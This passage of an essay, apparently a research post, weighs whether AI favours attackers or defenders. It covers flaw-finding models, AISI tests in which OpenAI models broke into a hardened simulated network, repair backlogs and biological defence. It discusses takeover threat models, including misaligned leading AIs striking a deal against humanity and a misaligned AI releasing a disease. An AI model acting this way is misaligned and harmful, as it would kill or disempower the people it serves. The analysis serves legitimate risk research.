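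| Flaws that each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders repair all they find | Usable by attackers if defenders repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

When defenders repair every flaw they find, attackers do best at a moderate level of search, where they find many flaws and defenders still miss half. As both sides search harder, defenders find nearly all the flaws and leave attackers few to exploit. But if defenders repair half or fewer of the flaws they find, attackers keep gaining as both sides search harder. Better tools for finding flaws therefore help the defence in the long run only if defenders repair enough of what they find.

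The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. This is a reason to give defenders AI tools at least as good as the attackers'. But AI also writes new code very quickly, and if programmers add flaws faster than anyone finds them, defenders can never fix them all.

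Defenders may never be able to cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship that fires missiles at incoming missiles. If each defensive missile has an 80% chance of stopping its target, an average of two missiles get through when ten are fired by each side, and twenty get through when each side fires a hundred. Adding missiles on both sides therefore makes matters worse for the ship, unless it can fill the sky with missiles that don't interfere with one another.

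Even if defence wins in the end, attackers could take over while they still have the advantage. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* points out that many states have conquered others during what may have been a temporary advantage. The conquerors later had to defend themselves too, but that did not help the states they had conquered.

### The second-strongest AI and the most ruthless owner

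The scenario *AI 2027* has two endings, and in the worse one an AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if technology advances that fast, the second-strongest AI can also build defences quickly.

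Buterin thinks this would eventually make critical software very secure. An attacker who alone has a superintelligent bug finder will find many bugs, but if everybody has one, developers can find them before releasing the code. He expects mistakes to remain in software that nobody bothers to secure, and in programs that do exactly what their designers specified but not what people wanted. He doesn't think either kind would let an attacker take control of "the thing keeping us alive".

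That seems too optimistic about mistakes in what designers ask for. The American missile code 00000000 was such a mistake, in one of the most critical systems there are.

Buterin hopes that personal AI advisers will protect people from manipulation in a similar way. Giving them first to politicians, officials and programmers might be enough to keep the most important decisions sound.

Buterin therefore rejects the plan of having one aligned AI win the race, since nobody could resist that AI if it turned out to be misaligned. He would rather let powerful AI spread enough to keep a balance of power, though he still favours slowing the arrival of superintelligence. He calls his arguments speculative and admits that a war with biological weapons would be extremely dangerous even with good defences.

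Buterin's plan also depends on the second-strongest AI being on humanity's side. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned and make a deal at humanity's expense. A theory of safe design would help his case by making the defenders' systems trustworthy.

Seth Herd is more worried about human owners. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he writes that "the only long-term prize goes to the most vicious" and expects the most ruthless owner to prepare in secret and attack first. Surprise would help the attacker, because explosions are harder to stop than to cause.

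Buterin and Herd could both be right, depending on how long the defences take to install. An AI that could design good air filters in a day would still need factories to make them and permission to put them in people's homes. The ruthless owner doesn't need permission to attack, and has a strong reason to do it before the defences are installed. Once strong defences are in place, attacking first is much less attractive because the victims can survive and respond.

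Herd's attacker is also most dangerous if nobody notices its preparations. Defenders with most of the world's computing power could watch for unexplained purchases of chips, electricity and machinery, but they would also have to watch a great many innocent people.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI could attack simulated company networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, in three of ten attempts and finished 22 steps on average. The attack would take a human about 20 hours. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

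AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier networks had contained a deliberate weakness for the models to find, but this one had none, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI published the results on 1 December, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the details.

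| OpenAI model | Successful attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

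This is strong evidence that good design alone no longer protects a network from the best models, but much weaker evidence that defenders would lose to them in practice. AISI tested the models without the safeguards that limit hacking in their public versions, and no security team was trying to catch them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Twelve successes against one network also do not show how often the model would succeed against others.

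The low cost could help either side. An attacker could try a thousand similar networks for about $168,000. A network's owner could spend $168 to find a way in before an attacker did, but would then have to close it. Nobody repaired weaknesses during AISI's test, so it measured only how well the models could find and exploit them.

AISI has also tried using AI for defence. In a two-week project, its staff used several leading models to search a test version of its own research platform for faulty settings. They found and fixed several problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This shows that defenders who have skilled engineers and control the system can find and fix problems within two weeks. Many hospitals and small companies have neither the engineers nor the authority to change the software they rely on.

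### Finding flaws and fixing them

Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

A steady share can still mean more exploited flaws, since 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400, compared with fewer than 700 if the same share applied in 2025. The share might also rise as attackers start using recently discovered flaws. Still, most of the newly recorded flaws had not led to known attacks, so the share attackers could use had not risen as sharply as the number of discoveries. The figures provide little information about flaws that only attackers know about, because nobody records those until a defender discovers them.

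Some developers have kept up well. The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand flaws in October, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). But Linux has thousands of contributors and the support of large companies, while many other open-source programs depend on a few volunteers.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. Some maintainers may have repaired flaws without anyone updating the ledger, and others may have received their reports only recently. A single count can't show how long repairs take, but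 it suggests that AI is finding flaws much faster than people are fixing them.

A long backlog can build up when AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them. Suppose a group of maintainers can repair 100 flaws a month and AI starts reporting 200. After a year, 1,200 flaws are waiting, which would take another year to repair even if no more were reported. AI can write repairs too, but someone has to check that each one works and doesn't break anything else.

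A software patch protects only those who install it. Publishing it also alerts attackers to the flaw, so anyone who delays installing it may be in more danger than before. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results by advising organisations to install patches within hours and connect fewer of their systems to the internet.

Recent attacks suggest that slow repair is a bigger problem than secret flaws. In early November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the rise in discoveries. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). But none of the weaknesses involved was new. AI, including cheap open-weight models, had made attacks cheaper, faster and more persistent. The agency gave no figure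 for the rise, so it is hard to compare with the growth in discoveries.

### Why biology may be different

A software company can write one repair and send it to a billion devices in a day, but protecting people against a new virus takes much longer. In January 2020, Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome. Testing and manufacturing took most of the year, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. At the end of 2021, about four in ten people in the world had still not received a dose of any Covid vaccine.

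AI could speed up vaccine design, but that stage was already short. It might also improve testing and manufacturing. People would still have to trust the vaccine, and their immune systems would need time to respond.

Finding every weakness is also harder in biology than in software. A particular version of a program has a finite number of flaws, and a good repair removes one from every updated copy. The human body has weaknesses that nobody can remove, and a defence against one disease may not work against another. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future research, so their model gives no reason to expect that defenders will eventually gain the advantage against them.

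Blocking the routes by which diseases spread is more promising. A good air filter can remove many kinds of airborne germ, including ones nobody has identified, and putting one in every crowded building would block much of the spread through the air. Buterin also wants sensors that detect unfamiliar genetic sequences, so that people would notice a new disease before it spread widely.

Fitting buildings with filters and sensors takes years. If owners installed them only when they renovated, and renovated every twenty years, a quarter of buildings would have them after five years. Governments could pay for faster work, as they would in a war, but they would need to start before an attack.

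A biological attack is in some ways easier to defend against than a computer attack. The attacker needs physical materials and somewhere to work, and a disease takes time to spread, whereas a computer attack can reach many countries within seconds. People can also slow a disease by staying at home.

Human attackers also have reason not to release a disease, because it might kill them or their families. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that a misaligned AI might not have this reason, because it doesn't depend on a living body. States usually need defences against their own weapons, since rivals tend to copy them, but an AI could use a weapon that harms only living things without needing such a defence. It would still need power stations and factories, so it would have to wait until machines could run them without human help.

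### Tests that could settle the matter

AISI could run Zero Energy again with a second AI defending the network. The defender might use the same model as the attacker, then a model that is six months older. Researchers would count how often the attacker reached its goal. They would also count how often the defender locked out staff who were doing their jobs, because a hospital, for example, couldn't use a defender that stopped every attack by turning off the network.

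If equally capable defenders usually won but defenders with older models usually lost, it would matter a great deal how soon companies gave defenders their best models. If defenders lost even with the same model as the attackers, giving it to everybody would be much more dangerous. Researchers could also double both sides' computing budgets several times to see whether attackers did better at first and then worse, as Garfinkel and Dafoe predict. These experiments would test Buterin's claim about opponents of nearly equal strength, but they could not show what a superintelligence far ahead of everyone else would do.

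A useful record of software repairs would include dates as well as totals. For each flaw, it would list the dates when somebody found it, the developer released a repair, 90% of affected machines had installed that repair, and the first known attack occurred. If most machines received the repair before attackers struck, better tools for finding flaws would probably favour defenders. If attackers usually struck first, faster discovery could make things worse until repairs sped up.

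Health officials could test physical defences against ordinary influenza. They could fit air filters in a hundred schools, choose another hundred at random for comparison, and measure how many children fell ill. They should also record how long the installation took, because filters that work well but take ten years to fit would not help against an attack next year.
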